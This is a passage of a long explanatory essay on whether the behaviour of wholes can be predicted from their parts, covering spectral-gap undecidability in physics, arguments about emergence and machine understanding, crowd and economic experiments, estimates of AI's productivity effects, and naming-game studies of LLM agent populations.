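Researchers later extended the result from grids to chains, and then to materials without edges. This mattered because edges can affect the gap of a finite piece. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem remains undecidable for infinite chains. They also found an algorithm that produces a decreasing series of upper limits that approach the gap's true value. No algorithm can produce lower limits that approach it in the same way, or always determine how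 close an upper limit is. For example, upper limits of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 are compatible with a gap of 0.009 and with no gap.

### Materials that change at a certain size

Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2015), in *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions*, whose article appeared in a journal in 2018, constructed materials for which the misleading sizes are known. On a small grid, the lowest-energy state is classical, meaning that each particle has a definite state of its own. On a larger grid, it is a state called the toric code, in which the particles are so closely linked across the whole grid that no measurement of a small region can reveal some of its properties. The size at which this happens depends on how many states each particle can be in:

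| States per particle | Longest side with classical behaviour |
|---|---|
| 6 | 15 |
| 7 | 84 |
| 8 | 420 |
| 9 | about 33 million |
| 10 | about 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ |

In the material with a threshold of 84, the classical state is a pattern of coloured tiles in which different rows repeat every 4, 3 and 7 columns. These cycles all end together only once every 84 columns, because 84 is the smallest number divisible by 4, 3 and 7. Bausch and colleagues added an energy penalty where this happens. On a grid too small to contain such a point, the classical state has an energy of −1 and the toric code has 0. On a larger grid, the penalty raises the classical state's energy to at least 1/2, so the toric code becomes the state of lowest energy.

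For the largest thresholds, the pattern records a computation, and the penalty applies when the computation halts. With ten states per particle, the pattern can contain a program that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps and then halts. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build a grid beyond that threshold.

The gap stays the same right up to the threshold, so a physicist could test every grid size up to 84, find the same behaviour each time, and still be wrong about the next. Testing more small grids does not help, because they are not a fair sample of all grids. The effect does not depend on precisely adjusted forces, and it would survive at temperatures slightly above absolute zero. Although extrapolation from small sizes fails in this case, someone who knew the rules for how the tiles combine could predict the threshold of 84 with simple arithmetic.

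### What is known about natural materials

An obvious objection is that mathematicians designed these materials to behave unusually. Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial", and Bausch and colleagues think sudden changes like theirs are unlikely in the systems physicists usually simulate. Natural size effects are often gradual. A gold particle a few nanometres wide melts hundreds of degrees below a gold ring, but the difference is roughly inversely proportional to the particle's width. It would roughly halve from 10 to 20 nanometres and again from 20 to 40, so someone who measured particles of those sizes could estimate the ring's melting point.

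There is also some evidence that a small disturbance can remove undecidability. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) examined the family of chains used earlier to prove the one-dimensional result. In these chains, special markers separate copies of the computation. Two contributions to the energy cancel almost exactly, leaving a remainder that shrinks extremely fast as the copies get longer. Even a tiny amount of extra energy at each marker outweighs this remainder beyond a certain length. Checking all chains up to that length then settles whether there is a gap. This applies to one family and one kind of disturbance, and it is unclear whether anything similar works for the two-dimensional materials.

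The best evidence that small samples can sometimes suffice comes from the spin-1 chain, a row of atoms that act as small magnets with three possible states, in which neighbours tend to point in opposite directions. Some real crystals contain similar chains. Duncan Haldane predicted in 1981 that the spin-1 chain has an energy gap, and simulations put the gap at about 0.41, but for decades nobody could prove that it existed. OpenAI published a computer-assisted proof in September 2026, based partly on calculations for rings of only 4 to 12 atoms.

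Grover (2026), in *Extensions of the Haldane gap proof*, explains how results for finite rings can cover every larger one. Imagine finding the state of two identical rings at the same low temperature. The purity is the probability that both are in the same state, and it is close to 1 if one state dominates. The proof also uses a second purity, calculated by exchanging the roles of length and temperature in the equations. If both purities are within u of 1, and u is at most 0.01, then for a ring twice as long at half the temperature both are within:

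5u²

Starting from 0.01, the shortfall drops to 0.0005 after one doubling and to 0.00000125 after two. At temperature T, a state with energy Δ above the lowest is e^(−Δ/T) times as probable as the lowest, in units where k = 1. Halving the temperature squares this factor. Each doubling also roughly squares the shortfall, so the same minimum gap holds after each one. A separate step covers the lengths in between.

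OpenAI's proof established a gap of more than 0.0038 for every even ring of at least 2,304 atoms. Lu (2026) checked the proof in *Bridging Gaps with Tensor Networks* and raised the minimum to 0.0729 for every even ring of at least 36 atoms. Lu also proved gaps for seven other chains and ladders, all with a kind of mirror symmetry in the interactions between neighbours that the argument requires. Grover extended the method to some two-dimensional materials, including a two-layer magnet for which calculations on grids of 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 are enough.

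This is consistent with the undecidability theorem, which rules out a method that always gives an answer. The new method proves that there is a gap if the starting calculation gives a favourable result, and otherwise leaves the question open. A few small rings are enough only because mathematicians have proved how a result at one size leads to a result at the next. No such proof is possible for a material that changes unexpectedly at size 85.

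For other natural materials the question is still open. The kagome magnet, a lattice of triangles and hexagons, is a good model of the mineral herbertsmithite. According to Xu and colleagues, large simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence of a gap, but simulations of infinitely long cylinders in 2017 found signs that there is none. Their algorithm shows only that the gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction, which is compatible with both results.

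### Three claims about emergence

The weakest claim about emergence is that a whole can have properties its parts lack. This is plainly true of melting points. Such properties can still be predictable, like the frequency at which a connected coil and capacitor oscillate.

A stronger claim is that people can discover some properties only by running the system or simulating it step by step. The philosopher Mark Bedau called this "weak emergence" in a 1997 paper of that name and illustrated it with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of squares, each live or dead and each with eight neighbours. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. All other squares die or stay dead.

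In Conway's Game of Life, a pattern of five live squares called the glider reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps, so anyone can work out without running the game that it will move a million squares in four million steps. The R-pentomino, another pattern of five live squares, spreads out chaotically and takes 1,103 steps to settle into pieces that stay still, repeat or glide away. Nobody knows how to find this number without running the game. Both patterns have the same number of live squares and follow the same rules, so whether a result can be predicted without running the game depends on how the squares are arranged.

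Mathematicians have proved that no shortcut can predict the fate of every pattern. A working computer can be built inside the Game of Life, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a pattern would die out would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. But weak emergence is compatible with the view that the parts and their rule determine the whole, since a simulation uses nothing else. Working out the answer may take as long as watching the system, but someone who has watched one R-pentomino knows what the next one will do.

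The strongest claim is that some properties of a whole do not follow from its parts, even in principle. C. D. Broad thought this was true of chemical compounds, which was reasonable until quantum mechanics explained chemical bonds. The undecidability of the spectral gap means that no single method can determine whether each material has a gap, but it doesn't support the strongest claim, because the materials follow no extra law when they become large. Anderson does not make this claim either, since he accepts that the fundamental laws cover everything.

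Broad had another example, which physics has not undermined in the same way. He thought that an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knew the exact structure of ammonia could predict what it would do to the lining of a nose, but not what it would smell like. If any property of a whole cannot be derived from its parts, even in principle, conscious experience is the most plausible candidate.

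### Arguments from what the parts lack

If a whole can have properties that its parts lack, it is a mistake to conclude that the whole lacks a property merely because every part does. For example, a person can understand English even though none of their neurons can. This mistake is a form of the fallacy of composition, as is concluding that a whole has a property merely because every part does.

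In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagines a thinking, perceiving machine enlarged until a visitor can walk inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to something without parts, and not to a machine. But a visitor inside an enlarged ice cube would also see only molecules pulling on one another, even though the ice has a melting point.

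Leibniz's argument is stronger than this comparison suggests, because the visitor to the mill sees both the parts and how they fit together. A physicist inside the ice cube who knew the forces between the molecules could in principle calculate when it would melt, but nobody knows how to calculate a perception from the motions of a machine. To conclude that machines cannot perceive, though, one must also assume that any property of a machine would be evident to someone who understood its mechanism, and the example of the mill gives no reason to believe that.

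In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concludes that running the right program is not enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer would do.

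According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a whole that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word. But Searle's answer assumes that nothing inside a man can have an ability he lacks, a principle that the philosopher Jack Copeland has rejected. One can imagine a device in a man's brain that solves equations he cannot.

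Searle also objects, correctly, that the systems reply offers no argument that the system understands. The reply exposes a gap in his argument that the system does not understand, but that gap is not evidence that it does. Searle has a separate argument that manipulating symbols by their shape can never give them meaning. That argument does not depend on the man's lack of understanding, so the systems reply alone does not refute it.

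People make a similar inference about language models when they say that a model trained to predict the next word cannot plan. Each step produces only one word, or part of one, and no single step is a plan. But the probability of a whole text is always a product of next-word probabilities:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first word, and P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. The equation also holds for texts by a poet who chooses each rhyme before starting the line. Predicting that poet's next word well may even require working out which rhyme is coming.

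The view that large wholes have properties of their own does not show that any particular language model plans. A program that suggests words by counting which pairs occur together most often also predicts the next word, but it does not plan. A model's size is not evidence of planning either, although some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Researchers have found signs of planning in one model as it wrote rhyming verse, but only by examining what happened inside it before the rhyme appeared.

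## Do people in a society behave as they do when studied alone?

Human societies are a good test of whether parts behave the same alone as together, because researchers can study people both ways. They can interview one person or give one household money, and then watch what happens when a whole town is involved. Even someone who knew what each person would do in every situation could be badly wrong about the group, because what people do changes the situation others face.

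### Two nearly identical crowds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each member of an imaginary crowd a threshold, which is the number of other people who must be rioting before that person joins in. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without encouragement. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which prompts the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

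If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

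The rule of combination is short. Let r be the share of the crowd that is rioting, and F(r) the share with thresholds of r or less. Then:

r at the next step = F(r at this step)

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the second crowd this happens at 1 per cent, because only one person in 100 has a threshold of 1 or less. One could therefore predict both outcomes from the full list of thresholds, but not from the average alone.

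Even a fair sample may not be enough to predict what a crowd will do. Granovetter also considers crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is 12, his equation gives about 4 rioters in every 100 people. If it is 13, everybody riots. A pollster who questioned 100 people drawn at random from a large city would typically misjudge the standard deviation by almost 1, and so could not tell whether to expect a few rioters or a riot by the whole city.

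Real people are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people act slightly at random, so that someone with threshold T who sees L per cent of the crowd rioting joins in with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

A large m makes people stick closely to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, people depart from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average. In the crowd that produced a single rioter, each of the two people with threshold 2 now has a 45 per cent chance of joining at the next step, and the person with threshold 3 has a 40 per cent chance. The chance that none of the other 99 joins is just over 1 per cent. Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability, especially in larger groups, because riots no longer stalled at small gaps in the thresholds. So Granovetter's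 most striking example depends on people being unrealistically consistent.

Their result does not justify judging a group by its average member. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1 and stick to it, no riot begins, even though they are on average far more willing to riot than the crowd in which everyone rioted. Macy and Evtushenko agree with Granovetter that, with or without some randomness, a group can get stuck in a state that does not reflect what its members want.

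In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment on a process similar to the one in Granovetter's model, which he had not tested on real crowds. About 14,000 people visited a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Some chose songs without knowing what others had chosen. The rest were divided into eight groups and could see how often members of their own group had downloaded each song. One song that came 26th among the people who chose independently came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so individual tastes mattered, but results for the songs in between could vary widely.

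### Households that all save at once

Krugman's point about families that all cut their spending at once is a version of Keynes's paradox of thrift, the best-known example in economics of a group behaving differently from its members. When every household tries to save more, their total saving may not rise. Suppose households in a closed economy spend 20 plus 80 per cent of their income, and firms invest 20. Income must equal total spending, so it is 200, of which households save 20. If they then try to save 10 more at every level of income, income falls to 150, and they still save only 20. Total saving cannot rise, because in such an economy it always equals investment, which is still 20. The paradox therefore depends on investment staying the same or falling when people spend less. This is most likely in a slump, when firms have idle workers and machines and interest rates are already near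 zero. If the central bank can cut interest rates enough for firms to borrow and invest more, or foreigners buy the goods that households no longer want, total saving can rise.

### Helping job seekers in France

Governments often pay agencies to help unemployed people find work, and in trials, people who get this help usually do better than people who don't. But the people who get help may simply be taking jobs that others would have had. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues designed an experiment to test this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012).

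Researchers studied young French graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. They first divided 235 local labour markets at random into groups in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible job seekers would be offered intensive help from a private agency. Then they chose at random who got the offer within each area. They could then compare job seekers with an offer, those without one in areas where others had offers, and those in areas where nobody did. A trial within a single town has no third group, so it cannot show whether the offers left people without one worse off.

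After eight months, job seekers with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those without one in the same areas. But the people without offers were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas with no programme. Compared with having no programme at all, then, an offer was worth only about:

2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4 percentage points

This is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between people with and without offers had also disappeared after a year.

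The evidence that other people lost out is weaker than the headline figures suggest. A loss at least this large would appear by chance nearly one time in ten, and for one kind of contract the measured loss was smaller and not statistically significant. Crépon and colleagues also expected the losses to grow with the share of people who had offers, but could not detect this. Their experiment had little power to detect it because eligible graduates were only about 19 per cent of young job seekers. Raising the share of eligible graduates with offers from 25 to 75 per cent therefore raised the share of all young job seekers with offers only from about 5 to 14 per cent.

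The losses fell mainly on men, which Crépon and colleagues had not expected and could not explain. Peirce warned that a pattern investigators notice only after looking at the results may be a fluke. Crépon and colleagues also found that losses were greatest where jobs were scarce, and this result is more trustworthy because they had predicted it from their economic model. A summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of social policies, puts the loss in the most competitive job markets at 7.7 points.

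Crépon and colleagues cite other studies that found less displacement. A British study found no significant effect on young people who were ineligible for a similar programme, and a study of an online job market found little sign of displacement. The French figures are therefore not a general estimate of how many jobs such programmes merely redistribute, but they do show that a trial which compares people only with their neighbours can greatly exaggerate a benefit.

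### Giving cash to villagers in Kenya

In western Kenya, interaction had the opposite effect. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages. For *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues randomly assigned groups of villages to have either two-thirds or one-third of their villages receive money. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof, a sign of poverty, received the cash. At its peak, the programme was worth over 15 per cent of those villages' annual output.

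Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they would have otherwise. The recipients' gain was roughly the same size, so someone who compared them only with their neighbours might have concluded that the money had done little. In the French trial, the same comparison would have overstated the programme's benefit, because the neighbours had been left worse off.

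The neighbours gained because recipients spent much of their money locally, which raised sales at local businesses and the wages they paid. Egger and colleagues estimate that people spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on local goods and services. If the people who received those 76 cents did the same, they would add another 58 cents, and the next group 44. Six rounds of spending would add up to about $2.60, and an endless series to about $3.20. The measured increase in local economic activity was about $2.50 for every dollar that arrived.

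Prices rose by only 0.1 per cent on average, so the extra spending bought more goods rather than just raising prices. Egger and colleagues suggest that many businesses had time to spare. The typical shop or workshop had no workers besides its owner, and non-farm businesses averaged 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for customers can serve twice as many without buying another mill.

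Spare capacity may explain why the two programmes had opposite effects on outsiders. The weak French job market had plenty of spare workers, and helping some of them compete did not create jobs for the others. The Kenyan programme brought in new customers, which the idle shopkeepers and millers lacked. Predicting a programme's effect on a whole town therefore requires knowing what is in short supply there, as well as how the programme affects its participants.

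The Kenyan experiment covered 300,000 people, and its result may not hold for a whole country of 50 million. The money came from foreign donors and amounted to less than 0.1 per cent of Kenya's output. If the government paid for a national programme out of taxes, taxpayers would have less to spend, and prices might rise faster once businesses had no idle time left.

Small trials can thus err in either direction, and researchers can measure the error by varying the share of people they treat. This works only if the areas they compare are large enough to include people affected indirectly. The average household in the Kenyan study lived within two kilometres of seven other villages, so even villages that received no money benefited from the programme. Comparing villages with and without payments would have missed part of the effect, so Egger and colleagues also varied how many neighbouring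 villages received money.

### Why nudges looked stronger in journals

An effect can shrink at scale even when people do not affect one another. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder letter or a simpler form. In 2022 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges from trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, on 23 million people, run by two large American "nudge units", which design nudges for government agencies. The share of people who did what the organiser wanted rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

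DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of this gap to selective publication, which distorts results more when trials are small. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 1.5 points, and researchers test it in many small trials whose results typically miss the truth by 3 points. A positive result must then reach about 5.9 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant successes, every published trial will exaggerate the effect at least about fourfold, even though each researcher measured it honestly. Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges.

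The published trials were an unfair sample of all trials, so the mistake was generalising from them, not combining parts. Publishing every trial would have corrected the journals' average, but varying the share of people who get a reminder letter would not have.

### Adding up the gains from artificial intelligence

Economists now face the same problem on a larger scale when they try to work out how much AI's benefits to individual workers add to the output of a whole economy. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) surveys experiments on individual workers, which show big gains. In one, 5,172 customer-support agents resolved 14 per cent more issues per hour with an AI assistant, and novices improved by 35 per cent. In another, people using AI took 40 per cent less time over professional writing tasks. In a third, management consultants using GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI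 released in 2023, worked about 25 per cent faster on suitable tasks, but on a task beyond the model's abilities they were 19 per cent less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it.

The standard rule for adding up such gains is the theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978:

growth in aggregate productivity = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here g₁ is the growth in the first industry's total factor productivity, the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital, and s₁ is that industry's sales divided by the country's total output (GDP). If an industry whose sales equal 5 per cent of GDP becomes 10 per cent more productive, the whole economy gains 0.5 per cent. The shares can add up to more than 1, because a more productive steel industry also makes cars and bridges cheaper. One can apply the same rule to tasks by multiplying each task's share of total costs by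 the saving on it.

This simple sum works even though industries affect one another in many ways, because the shares are measured in the actual economy and already reflect how much other industries depend on each one. The theorem also requires competitive, efficient markets, in which a worker or machine is worth about the same wherever firms use it. Moving a few workers between industries then makes little difference to total output. The gains must also be small enough to leave the shares almost unchanged. Under these conditions, productivity gains are nearly aggregative in Wimsatt's terms.

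Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of the theorem to estimate the effect of AI over ten years. About 20 per cent of American work consists of tasks that AI could affect, and he assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of these within the decade. That is about 4.6 per cent of all tasks. For the saving on each task he takes 27 per cent of labour costs, the average of the 14 per cent in customer support and the 40 per cent in writing. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so this is about 14.4 per cent of the whole cost of the task. The total gain is then:

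0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He expects smaller savings on tasks that depend heavily on context, and lowers his estimate to less than 0.53 per cent.

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, get much larger figures from the same general approach. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) estimates that AI will add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth over ten years. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 American industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own choice of evidence and got about 0.7. They also tried a different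 method, which assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as electricity or information technology once did, and got between 0.8 and 1.3.

| Estimate | Points added to growth each year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, upper figure | about 0.07 | 0.66% |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5% to 6.2% |
| Aghion and Bunel, using Acemoglu's formula | about 0.7 | about 7% |
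| Filippucci and colleagues, upper figure | 0.9 | about 9% |

These estimates differ mainly in the numbers that go into the rule. Acemoglu multiplies three of them: the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those for which firms will use it, and the saving on each. Doubling all three makes the result eight times larger, or 5.3 per cent, which is within the range of the OECD's first paper. None of these changes would be outlandish. The experiments behind his 27 per cent figure tested AI from 2023 or earlier, which was far weaker than what firms can buy now, and better models can do more tasks and save more time on each. How quickly firms will adopt AI is harder to judge. The OECD economists also use a model in which industries buy from one another, so cheaper software or legal advice lowers costs elsewhere.

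The task experiments may also exaggerate the benefit to the economy, as the French job trial would have without its third group. If an AI assistant helps a firm write better advertisements, the firm may win customers from its rivals, but much of this advantage disappears once the rivals have the same assistant. Acemoglu argues that some new uses of AI, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, have negative value to society even if they are profitable.

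### The task that did not speed up

Hulten's theorem fails when gains are large and one task depends on another. Suppose a job consists of two tasks that each take half the time, and AI makes the first one ten times faster. The job now takes:

0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time

The worker therefore does the whole job only 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if the first task took no time at all, the job would go only twice as fast. Applying the theorem to the growth in each task's speed, with the original shares of one half, would predict that the job goes √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. The prediction is too high because the first task's share of the time shrinks as the task gets faster, here from half to 9 per cent. Making that task ten times faster again would speed up the job by only 9 per cent.

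Checking AI's output can use up some of the time it saves. Hazan cites a study by the software company Workday in which workers spent 37 to 40 per cent of the time that AI seemed to save them on reviewing and correcting its work. In the example, AI saves 45 per cent of the original time. If checking uses up 40 per cent of that saving, the job takes 73 per cent of the original time and the worker is only about 1.4 times as fast.

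Entire economies may have bottlenecks too. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the slowest tasks limit the rest. They argue that automation raised productivity in the past mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. In their simulation, automation makes growth accelerate slowly for at least 75 years. Output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would be at a constant growth rate, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. These percentages are not directly comparable with Acemoglu's, because the constant rate already includes the benefits of automation at its usual pace. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, because they relied on ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over.

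If AI makes software much cheaper but does little for hairdressing, people may spend a larger share of their income on hairdressing, where productivity barely grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Filippucci and colleagues find that it slows growth only slightly if customers readily switch to the products that have become cheaper, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

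Bottlenecks also make it hard to predict future gains from past ones. In the two-task job, making the first task ten times faster made the worker 1.8 times faster overall. If AI later does the same for the second task, the job will take a tenth of its original time, so this improvement alone will make the worker another 5.5 times faster. Someone who judged AI by the first improvement would greatly underestimate the second. One would therefore expect small gains so far whether AI will start doing the remaining tasks next year or never do them.

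### The productivity figures for 2026

American productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The bureau had first estimated 3.6 per cent, and the 1.3-point revision is larger than any yearly effect of AI in the table above. Growth is steadier over longer periods. Output per hour rose 2.4 per cent over the year, and it has risen by an average of 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019. That is faster than the average of 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947.

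Output per hour can rise because people work better or because firms stop paying for hours they did not need. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck, argues for the second explanation. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and later let the surplus shrink. Luck notes that output has been growing at about its old pace while hours have grown much more slowly. In the technology boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 per cent a year.

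Luck then compared industries. If AI had caused the rise in productivity, the industries most exposed to it should have improved most. He tried six measures of exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022 or where productivity accelerated. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept in 2021 did predict where hours later grew more slowly.

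Another sign comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's estimate of total factor productivity, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder. Luck reports that this measure grew by just 0.07 per cent over the year to early 2026. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. They add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) also describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour.

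This is good evidence against a large effect up to 2024, but weaker evidence about 2026. Luck's industry productivity figures stop in 2024, when AI could do much less and fewer firms used it. His comparison could also miss gains in particular firms that were too small to show up across a whole industry. A new technology can also lower measured productivity at first, because firms pay people to reorganise work around it before they have anything extra to sell. Electric motors took about four decades to raise productivity noticeably, because factories built around steam engines had to be redesigned.

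Some economists already see an effect. Hazan cites Filippo Bontadini, Carol Corrado and colleagues, who attribute about half of the growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024 to software and AI, including ordinary software. Their method assumes that each kind of capital contributes to output in proportion to the income it earns, so it cannot show independently that the spending paid off. The Harvard economist Jason Furman gives a much smaller estimate. He thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, according to Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That would be about one-thirtieth of the almost 17 per cent rise in productivity over that time.

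Reports from firms conflict. Hazan describes a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries in which more than 80 per cent said productivity had not changed over three years, although about 70 per cent of the firms were using AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. Executives choose what to tell investors and have good reason to mention successes, so their remarks are no more representative than the nudges reported in academic journals.

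### What would settle the disagreement

More years of national figures would help test only the largest estimates. Suppose that productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. A ten-year average would still be uncertain by about 0.3 points. If economists knew what growth would have been without AI, they could distinguish a yearly gain of 0.9 points from Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07, but not a gain of 0.25.

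Hours of work would be more informative in the short run. If firms have mainly been shedding surplus workers, productivity growth should fall back once the surplus is gone and they start hiring normally. If AI is responsible, output per hour should keep growing quickly even as hours rise, as it did in the 1990s. Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 would also let economists repeat Luck's comparison for a period when AI was more capable and more common. A strong link between exposure to AI and productivity would count heavily against his explanation.

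Neither test would show how much firms gain at one another's expense. To measure that, researchers could copy the French experiment by offering an AI system to none of the firms in some local markets, and to a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of them in others. They could then compare firms without the system in each kind of market. If those firms did worse where more of their competitors had it, part of the measured gain would be business taken from rivals. If they did better, perhaps because their suppliers had become cheaper or their customers richer, studies of single firms would underestimate the benefit. The researchers would need to choose businesses that compete locally, such as builders or law firms, since a software company's rivals may be anywhere in the world.

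They would also have to time whole jobs, from the first request to the finished product, and record which steps still needed a person. Acemoglu and the OECD economists mostly disagree about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon. Repeating these measurements with each new generation of models would show whether fewer steps needed a person.

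## Can a population of AI agents be predicted from one agent?

AI agents are much easier to compare alone and together than people are. Crépon and colleagues had to run an experiment across 235 labour markets to find out how helping some job seekers affected others. With a language model, a researcher can describe a situation, ask for a decision thousands of times, and change one detail of the prompt while keeping the rest fixed. They can then run many copies of the model together, with each copy's answers included in the others' prompts, and compare the group with the single agent.

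Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, point out another advantage of studying large language models (LLMs) rather than people. People may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it, but a model given the same prompt has the same chance of giving each answer in a test as in a population. So if a prediction about a group of agents fails, the researcher has either combined the answers wrongly or asked the single agent the wrong questions.

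### The naming game

The naming game is a simple model of how a group can settle on a word without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran it with groups of 24 agents, each group made up of copies of one model. Software picks two agents at random, and each names a letter from a list of ten. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five turns, with both players' letters and the points. The prompt does not mention a group, and agents earn nothing for wider agreement.

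Groups of all four models tested nevertheless settled on a single letter. Any of the ten letters would have worked equally well, so each should have won about equally often, but some won far more often than others. Two versions of Llama 3 preferred some letters on their first move, which could explain why their groups favoured those letters. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no significant preference at the start, yet their groups favoured particular letters too.

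To find out where this bias came from, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, such as M and Q. After a match, an agent almost always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. The bias appeared on the third turn. In one model, an agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Testing first moves could not have revealed this advantage for M, but a tester could have found it in a single agent by giving that agent an invented record of two failed turns.

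Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that models asked about the prompt described a two-player game and recommended repeating whichever letter first succeeded. In a group, rigidly following that advice would prevent agreement, because different pairs start with different letters. The reply is more convincing about the bias than about the agreement, because published research on the naming game would lead a reader to expect agreement but gives no reason to expect a preference for M over Q.

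### Preferences that change with the size of the group

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the game to four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman". With two words there are only 1,365 possible records of up to five turns. For each record, they obtained the model's probability of choosing each word next. These probabilities let them simulate very large groups without running the model at every turn, and the simulations closely matched groups of live agents.

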